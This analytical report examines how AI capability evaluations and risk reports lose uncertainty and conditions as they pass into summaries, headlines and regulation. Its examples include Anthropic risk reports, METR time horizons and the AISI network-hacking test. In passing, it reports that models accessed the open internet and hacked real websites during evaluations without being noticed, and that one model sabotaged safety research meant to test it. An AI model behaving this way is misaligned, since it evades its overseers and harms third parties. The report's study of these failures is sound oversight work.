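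The claims also depend on one another. Mowshowitz points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. A reader who saw six separate claims might think that the conclusion had six independent supports. On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" allows a probability of up to a third. Even if strong covert capabilities were that likely, a catastrophe would be much less likely, since the model would also have to be misaligned and succeed in causing harm.

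Putting an exact figure such as 0.3% on such claims could suggest much more knowledge than anyone has, because Anthropic can't observe how often undetected misalignment occurs. A range like CSET's would avoid this and still show whether "very unlikely" meant one in ten or one in a thousand.

Anthropic wrote that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it attributed the change to recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. By Mowshowitz's account, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic did not notice until a later review. The late discovery is direct evidence against the assumption that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but disputes the claim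 about pervasive misalignment, arguing that people are unlikely to prevent harm from a problem they have not detected.

Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly despite the higher rating, though it had no plans to release Model 2. The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic's confidence fell, but it has no fixed consequence under the policy.

The risk report also shows how a "yes" can protect less than it seems to. Anthropic had applied classifiers against biological weapons since it released Opus 4 in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on a large number of conversations with contractors until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the risk report for security specialists, treats this disclosure as retroactively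 worsening the rating for known weapons. The original decision about the model's capability may have been right, but estimates of the remaining risk were based on the assumption that the safeguards were on.

The measurements for automated research conflicted. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. But on Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Rating the risk therefore meant deciding how much weight to give each measure. Anthropic rated it as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found noticeably less conviction behind this rating than before, partly because the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

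### The dispute over holistic judgement

Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety. This objection matters most when a company decides that a model is below a threshold. When Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, or OpenAI treats one as High, the company has to show that its safeguards work and no longer needs weak test results as evidence of safety. But a decision that a model is below a threshold, such as Anthropic's on CB-2, still depends on the argument that the test results show a lack of capability.

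Companies that leave explanations out of their public reports might have stronger arguments in private. METR (2026) could partly check this for Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk from automated research was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this access, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the small size of a survey that Anthropic relied on and the wording and level of detail of the survey's questions. The conclusion could still be true.

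The companies have a reasonable case against binding scores. They write their policies months or years before they test a model, and by then a test may have become too easy or turned out to measure the wrong thing. If the manipulation test's score had been binding, for example, a saturated exercise with simulated people would have decided the matter. OpenAI's committee can similarly discount a result if the method was poor. A company that follows scores mechanically could also ignore a danger that nobody wrote a test for.

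The same freedom lets a company find reasons to discount an inconvenient result. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. His criticism is that a threshold is useful as a commitment only if a company honours it even when doing so is against its interests, because people under pressure to release a model tend to rationalise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the new policy's flexibility means outsiders have to trust the company.

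In these cases, Anthropic used its discretion sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. It held back Mythos Preview when its policy did not require it to, and raised its misalignment rating because of doubt alone. It also set aside the manipulation score and revised CB-2 shortly before a difficult decision. Each choice has a defensible explanation, but outsiders see only the cases a company discloses, so they can't work out how often judgement makes the final answer more cautious than a fixed rule would.

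Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, the policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so a mistaken "no" would also remove the requirement for the review most likely to catch the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but it did not request one for the August report.

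## What is lost when results reach summaries, launch posts and the press?

Officials, journalists and other researchers describe test results in far fewer words than the testers did. For some results from 2026, enough of these accounts are public that we can see which numbers and conditions each writer kept.

### METR's time horizons

Like AISI, METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Its main figure is the 50% horizon, the length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve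 has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are shorter. If β is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model with a 2-hour horizon may succeed every time on some 2-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

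METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. According to a 4o4-ai.pages.dev summary of one of its technical notes, the bootstrap resamples about 80 families of related tasks, which contain about 230 tasks in total. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which some of the company error bars discussed earlier leave out.

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) stressed in a note on the method's limits that the horizon "is not precise" and that readers should take those error bars seriously. If horizons double every seven months, the interval covers about two years of progress.

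The upper end is so high because METR has few long tasks. Some bootstrap samples leave out most of the tasks the model fails, and the curve fitted to the remaining tasks gives a much longer horizon. METR would have been surprised to find that Opus 4.5 had a horizon above 20 hours.

This problem gets worse as models improve. If a model solved every task, a longer time horizon (h) would always fit the results better, so the data alone would set no upper limit on it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

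*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which is not METR's work, shows how much an estimate can depend on tasks the model fails. For short questions that Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Astra's real answers were unchanged, but the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour, well below the original estimate.

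Mistakes in the analysis can also change the results. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that discourages the fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The bootstrap could not have exposed the error, because METR applied the same faulty calculation to every redraw.

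*How to game the METR plot* objects to the curve itself. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take 1 to 2 hours. It solved none of the 2 to 4 hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The essay argues that people were drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from just 14 samples. But the intervals have passed at least one check, since the new values were generally inside the old intervals when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January 2026.

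*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary published in April, leaves out the intervals. It lists horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In February, METR had first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The March correction probably explains the lower figure. A reader who saw both numbers without the interval might think that one was a mistake or that the 2.5-hour difference was meaningful.

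The summary describes the tasks as lasting up to 8 hours, but the horizon it gives for Opus 4.6 is longer than that. The description fits METR's original study, while the Opus 4.6 figure comes from the later, larger set of tasks. The summary also claims that the latest models solve 8-hour expert tasks in under two hours. This seems to confuse human time with agent time, because a horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and METR doesn't report exact completion times for agents.

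The same summary kept other kinds of uncertainty. It gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for when models might handle tasks that take an expert a month. It also includes the caveat that human maintainers rejected half the code changes that had passed an automated test, which is a reason to doubt that passing such tests means the work is useful.

### A hacking test and its headlines

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but Thesis9's explainer *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

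For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 76% to 100%. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is counted as a failure, that model's interval is 65% to 99%. Both models can clearly break into this network more often than not, so run-to-run variance is a minor concern compared with the conditions of the test.

AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would.

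Leaving out any of these conditions makes the result sound more alarming. But AISI also warned that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, and omitting that warning makes them sound less capable than they may be. The size of the network could matter either way, since a smaller network has fewer ways in but also less to search.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did much of the shortening itself. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the safeguards were off but does not give the result. The accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), opens with the result "in every completed run" and the same warning about safeguards, but its opening paragraphs don't mention the missing defenders or the setup mistake. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, then announced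 on X that the models "blew through them the first time we tested", and mentioned none of the conditions.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, responded the same day with advice for all organisations. The NCSC gives its judgement of the result in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the advice was to reassess cyber risk, expose less to the internet and patch within hours. That advice makes sense even with the conditions attached to the result, because an organisation has little to lose by patching faster.

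Several headlines used the time from the fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opens with that run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run, reported further down, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Shanklin (2026) also put the fastest time in the headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

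An attacker who ran a dozen copies at once could reasonably care about the fastest one, but would have to pay for all twelve. The $50 figure would therefore be misleading even if the five-hour figure were not.

The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl went further with its headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British defences in 5 hours. Experts spent months building them". Readers learn that this was a test only from the description underneath. Thesis9 points out that such comparisons set the time AISI took to build the test against the time a model took to pass it, rather than comparing human attackers with AI ones.

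AISI ran one test 12 times, but the "all 12 tests" in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) sounds like 12 different networks. Success on 12 networks picked at random from a larger group would suggest that the model could break into at least three quarters of that group. Twelve successes on one network are very little evidence of how many others it could break into.

EconoTimes also wrote that neither model "obtained login credentials". Thesis9 said that the models had none when they started. EconoTimes's wording presents this starting condition as an outcome, so a reader might conclude that the models never acquired credentials during the attack.

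The table compares what readers see first. An account marked "no" may include the condition later, as EconoTimes does for all three.

| Account | Result as first stated | Safeguards off | No active defenders | Extra starting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the technical report | None given | Yes | No | No |
| Opening of the AI Security Institute post | Solved in every completed run | Yes | No | No |
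| De Zoete's post on X | "Blew through" on first use | No | No | No |
| Constantin, headline and subheading | Beaten in five hours, on first use | Yes | No | No |
| Shanklin, headline and description | Cracked in five hours | No | No | No |
| EconoTimes, headline and subheading | All 12 tests completed | No | No | No |
| Thesis9, first paragraph | All 12 attempts, with the quickest run labelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

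The setup mistake matters for OpenAI's threshold decision as well as for the headlines. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. In a post before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The other, which Zero Energy mainly tests, is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

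The models' extra access may have let them skip part of the first stage of an attack, so the evidence for "end-to-end" is weaker than for the rest of that definition. They still found a route through the network that nobody had planted, which the extra access explains less easily. AISI plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". When it later released the model as Critical, readers could see that an earlier possibility had become a finding.

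OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model has tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests. But according to Thesis9, approved security users can get a more permissive version, with monitoring. The test is probably a better guide to what those users could do than to what the public could.

AISI's earlier reporting included more of the numbers. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April on The Last Ones, the easier network described above, it reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Its chart labelled the shaded band as the range from the worst run to the best and gave the number of runs behind each line. In the December post, AISI wrote only that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack.

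The shorter version in the December post is accurate, but it omits that the earlier model succeeded only 3 times out of 10 (Wilson interval 11% to 60%), so readers can't tell that the model usually failed. Here the omission makes progress since April look smaller than it was.

News summaries can keep a result's conditions in a few words. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which covered a later test of GPT-5.5, noted in its key points that the model had succeeded "only on a network with no active defenses in place".

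### Regressions in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Headlines about Zero Energy made a model sound more dangerous than the test had shown. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, accuses Anthropic of making test results sound more reassuring than they were. CAISS compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

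The most striking regression appeared in AISI's testing, which Anthropic included in the card. Simula reports that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test its behaviour. CAISS also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at handling self-harm risks and at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model.

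By CAISS's own account, Anthropic disclosed the bad results, and the complaint is about their placement and framing. The claim that the headline was misleading depends on CAISS's reading of the card, because Simula's summary quotes neither the headline nor the passage about AISI's tests, and readers cannot judge the claim from it. Anthropic did not reassure readers about everything in the card, since it called its verdict on novel weapons less clear than for earlier models.

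Simula's summary also omits information that readers need. It gives the ratio "seven times more likely" without the two rates behind it, which makes it hard to interpret, like the uplift ratios discussed earlier. The summary does not specify which older versions AISI tested or how many times it tested them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AISI ran each model 200 times, and the older one compromised the research once while the newer one did so seven times. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 56, so the two models might not differ at all. With 20 and 140 cases, the ratio would still be seven and a summary would use the same sentence, but the interval would be about 4.6 to 10.7, and the increase would be beyond reasonable doubt.

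A sevenfold increase from a very low rate could still be important, because a model that does a large share of a company's safety research has many chances to interfere with it.

CAISS did not find Anthropic worse than its competitors overall. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with other models and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data). But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details of contamination, and for a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outsider who tested the public model without knowing about the safeguard could mistake its effect for a lack of ability.

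Outsiders had little chance to check any of this with new tests. By the time Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control directive. CAISS also noted that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

### Explanations for the losses

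In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people in an organisation draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. The recipients can't easily check the reasoning, so they have to trust the sender. March and Simon saw this as a normal result of dividing up work, because an executive who had to read all the evidence would have no time for other work.

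This fits much of what happened to the Zero Energy result. AISI's technical staff reported runs and conditions, its chief executive said the models had "blown through" the test, and the NCSC told organisations about a step change. The managers who receive the NCSC's advice mostly have to trust it. METR's horizons similarly lost their intervals when a range of task lengths was reported as "about 12 hours".

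But March and Simon were writing about organisations whose members depend on what colleagues tell them. AISI published its technical report, so later writers could go back to the evidence. Thesis9 went back at least to AISI's full account, and its opening paragraph includes more of the conditions than AISI's does. Later writers can therefore recover information lost in a public chain, which may not be possible inside a company.

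The economist Charles Manski argues in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that analysts have incentives to express more certainty than their evidence supports, because other researchers reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office gives lawmakers single-number estimates of what a bill will cost over ten years.

The evidence that incentives are the main cause is mixed. If they were, writers should drop details that weaken a striking claim and keep those that strengthen it. Headline writers chose the five-hour run over the 15-hour median, which is consistent with Manski's argument. The technical abstract, the opening of AISI's post and KBY's subheading all include the absence of a planted route, which makes the models look more capable, and omit the setup mistake. But the abstract and AISI's opening also keep the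 warning that safeguards were off, even though it makes the result less alarming. None of the headlines used "a floor, not a ceiling", which would have been more dramatic.

Writers can also have opposing incentives. A news site gains readers from an alarming result, while a company about to sell a model may prefer a reassuring one. If CAISS is right about the card's headline, these incentives would help explain why one shorter account exaggerated the danger and the other played it down. They would not explain OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical capability, unless the company expected to benefit from appearing both careful and far ahead.

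Deadlines explain little about the Zero Energy coverage. EconoTimes published a two-minute read on the day of the announcement that mentioned the missing defenders, the setup mistake and the disabled safeguards. Shanklin's headline, published a day later, left them out. Time pressure may matter more in pre-launch testing. METR's evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check for runs in which the agent cheated.

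METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, though some of its tasks are private, and a journalist can look up its intervals, so secrecy is not a good explanation for their loss either. It is a better explanation for the benchmark results that CAISS could not verify. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out an interval for a test if the company has not disclosed the questions, settings and number of runs.

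## What do existing standards and laws require?

No law requires an AI company to publish the number of questions, the settings and the number of runs behind a test score. The most detailed rules on these points are voluntary. The laws require much less detail about individual tests, but a company that breaks the law can be fined.

### STREAM's six groups of criteria

STREAM, the reporting standard McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers question sets and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

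| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how graders worked and how often they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version took the test, which safeguards were on, and how testers sought the model's best performance |
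| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely future performance, time for review, and disagreements |

A report earns partial credit on a criterion for meeting the minimum and full credit for also giving further details. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and none of the reports from spring 2025 did.

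To meet the minimum for uncertainty, a company must report a confidence interval with its level, a standard error or another suitable measure. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs and give the figures in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. The human baseline also needs an uncertainty measure for full credit, because a comparison with experts depends on both scores.

The criterion doesn't specify which sources of uncertainty the interval has to include. In one of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example reports the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Ten runs with that much variation would produce an interval of about 5.1 points either side, close to the 5.2 points in the first example, so that interval seems to include only the variation between runs.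 A company that copied this approach could leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions and still earn full credit.

The elicitation criteria require more detail. A company has to name the version it tested and, if it did not test the released model, estimate the difference in capability. It has to describe the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them, and report how often the model refused if refusals affected the results. It also has to list its elicitation methods, including the prompting style, the tools, the scaffold and any sampling strategy, such as keeping the best of several answers.

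For full credit, the company must also describe how it designed the prompts, what data it used for fine-tuning, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the limits on tokens or time. One example describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. A reader could compare those resources with an attacker's, but could not do so if the company wrote only "custom fine-tuning".

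STREAM's criterion on future performance comes close to calling for an estimate of the elicitation gap, but does not do so directly. Under this criterion, a company's report should explain how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better techniques and tools, and what that would mean for the risk level. If anyone can download the model, the forecast should also cover the next 12 to 24 months.

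### Falsification, time and disagreement

Two of STREAM's criteria concern evidence that would have changed the company's conclusions. For each test that matters to the decision, the company should report the score ranges that would indicate the capability is present or absent, and state whether it chose them before or after the test. It should also describe what results could have significantly changed its overall conclusion.

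Full credit also requires the company to disclose whether it registered these conditions in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's example, a company tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that the model will move to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks or improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The company can reinterpret the evidence later if it acknowledges the change. A company that admits it registered nothing can still earn full credit, because STREAM grades only the reporting.

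The same is true of the time allowed for interpretation. At a minimum, a company must give some indication of how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and full credit requires a rough figure. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried process and point to past releases where this happened. But a company that reported a single afternoon would still receive full credit, and readers could then decide how much to trust the verdict.

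The company has to state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose, even if none did. For full credit, it must summarise them and explain how it dealt with them, for instance by saying whether senior leaders knew about them before deciding to release the model. In the example, three of eight team members dissent, each for a different reason. An outside panel supports the majority by two to one, and the company keeps its risk rating but adds monitoring and brings forward the next evaluation.

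A verdict of "below the threshold" would normally leave out all of that. The criterion is also one of the hardest to check, because outsiders can't verify a claim that there was no notable disagreement unless an employee speaks up or an independent evaluator has seen the discussions.

None of STREAM's criteria covers the executive summary or the launch post, so a company could satisfy all of them in the body of its report and still omit every interval and every dissent from the version most people read. STREAM also offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues planned to update the standard and thought extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly simple, but version 1 appears to be the only one as of December 2026.

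### Guidance from government institutes

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *Best Practice* guide mentioned earlier, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts. AISI says it is the network's first such document. It addresses outside evaluators, who often have less money and access than a company's own staff.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers uncertainty measures in one sentence, in a list of common problems in the section on debugging. It recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also recommends running several trials per question but doesn't say how many.

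The network wants evaluators to record every elicitation setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final setup. That record would show whether the published score came from a serious search or from the first prompt that worked. Under the guide, evaluators should also report the reasoning effort alongside the results, document whether safeguards were on, and disclose any sign in the output that the model recognised the test. The guide doesn't specify how much of the elicitation record should be public.

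The guide's glossary describes a stricter form of preregistration than STREAM's. Evaluators would write, review and approve their experiments, and draft reports of the results, before setting up the model. This would make it harder to choose a flattering summary statistic after seeing the scores. But the guide excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help a company decide what a score means for a threshold. It also excludes red-teaming and uplift trials, and leaves most of the problems specific to agent tasks to other documents.

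The network built on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) announced in February that its AI centre had released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment, and the network was still citing the initial draft in July. NIST's separate statistical report, discussed earlier, can help evaluators calculate an interval, but companies have no duty to use its methods.

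In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It defines these as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, so an interval based only on repeated runs of the same questions would not be enough.

The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval described earlier. ISED adds that a second model with 87 correct answers might not be better. This would be true even if the second model got everything the first did, plus four more, because if two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

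ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any other potential conflict of interest. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. If a dataset is too dangerous to publish, for example, evaluators should explain how they built and validated it, and possibly provide invented examples.

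Governments have not decided how much of this to standardise. The open questions listed in AISI's account of a network discussion include what information evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be. ISED warns that very rigid rules could encourage companies to game them.

### Standards for outside evaluators and academics

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record the context of an evaluation, such as limits on computing resources and data access, as well as whether anyone independently reviewed the work. A reader could use that information to judge whether a low score might reflect a shortage of resources.

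The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in the launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, so it is closer to Audit Cards than to STREAM, which lists the same details to report whether a company or an outsider ran the test.

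Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist for academic studies. It covers the exact model version, the test date, whether reasoning was on, and the tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings. They would prefer other reporting standards to absorb these items, so that researchers use the checklist separately only where no other standard applies.

### The industry's limits on public disclosure

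The AI companies' own proposal would keep more of this information from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects discussions among the AI developers that belong to the forum. It sorts information about biological safety tests into tiers for the public, trusted networks of experts, and the few parties directly responsible for managing the risk.

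The public tier includes the general method, how the evaluators calculated their results, the main findings and the study's limitations, including its statistical power. The trusted tier includes detailed interpretation of the results and most information about elicitation, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. A member of the public could therefore learn that a test was too small to support a firm conclusion, but not whether the evaluators had tried hard to get the model's best performance.

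The Frontier Model Forum worries that details of elicitation could show attackers how to improve a model. It acknowledges that many experts want these details to be public, and suggests a compromise of publishing the hours of effort or general techniques such as tool use. Hours are a poor substitute because a team can put a lot of work into a bad setup. In METR's tests of GPT-4, for example, two popular scaffolds did worse than a much simpler one.

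Some experts the forum consulted want companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. I think this openness doesn't conflict with security in most cases, because if the model really lacks the capability, describing failed attempts to elicit it gives an attacker little help.

But if the claim is wrong, the description could show an attacker what is left to try, so a company might reasonably give the most sensitive details to a government institute instead.

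### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with elicitation directly. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company sends a model report to the European Commission's AI Office when it brings one of the most capable models to the European market.

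The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it sandbags, and match the elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. According to the network's guide, the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the results are sound for the test itself), external validity (they carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

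The Code handles uncertainty mainly through safety margins. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a company must leave a margin for the limits of its assessment (the Code's example is weak elicitation). In the model report, the company must justify its decision, describe the margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last requirement covers changes after the decision, such as a new scaffold that uses up the margin, whereas STREAM's covers results that would have changed the verdict at the time. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular interval or number of runs.

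The public sees less than the AI Office. Companies publish a summary of the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. A company could therefore report uncertainty in full to the regulator and leave it out of the public version. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

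METR (2025) released a template safety framework to help companies write their policies. The template has separate sections on the qualifications of evaluation teams, the resources they need, the rigour of their tests and the contents of model reports. An older version followed the Code's third draft.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

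The law doesn't mention confidence intervals, numbers of runs or elicitation. A company could probably comply with a short account of each assessment and its verdict. If it redacts something to protect trade secrets or security, it has to describe the nature of the redaction and explain it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover a launch post as well as a model report. If a company knew that its interval extended well past a threshold but announced that it had ruled the capability out, the state could argue that the announcement was misleading. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company could reply that it had relied on other evidence. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which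 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it adds no specific rules on uncertainty or elicitation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

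All three legal texts also apply before a public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, explains that they require companies to plan for the risks of using models internally and to write reports on those risks. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, so a company may need to judge a model's capabilities well before it writes a system card. In California, companies send summaries of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public.

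### What embedded evaluators can publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

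METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

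METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Readers therefore know that the conclusion is uncertain and rests partly on evidence they haven't seen, but they can't judge how strong that evidence is.

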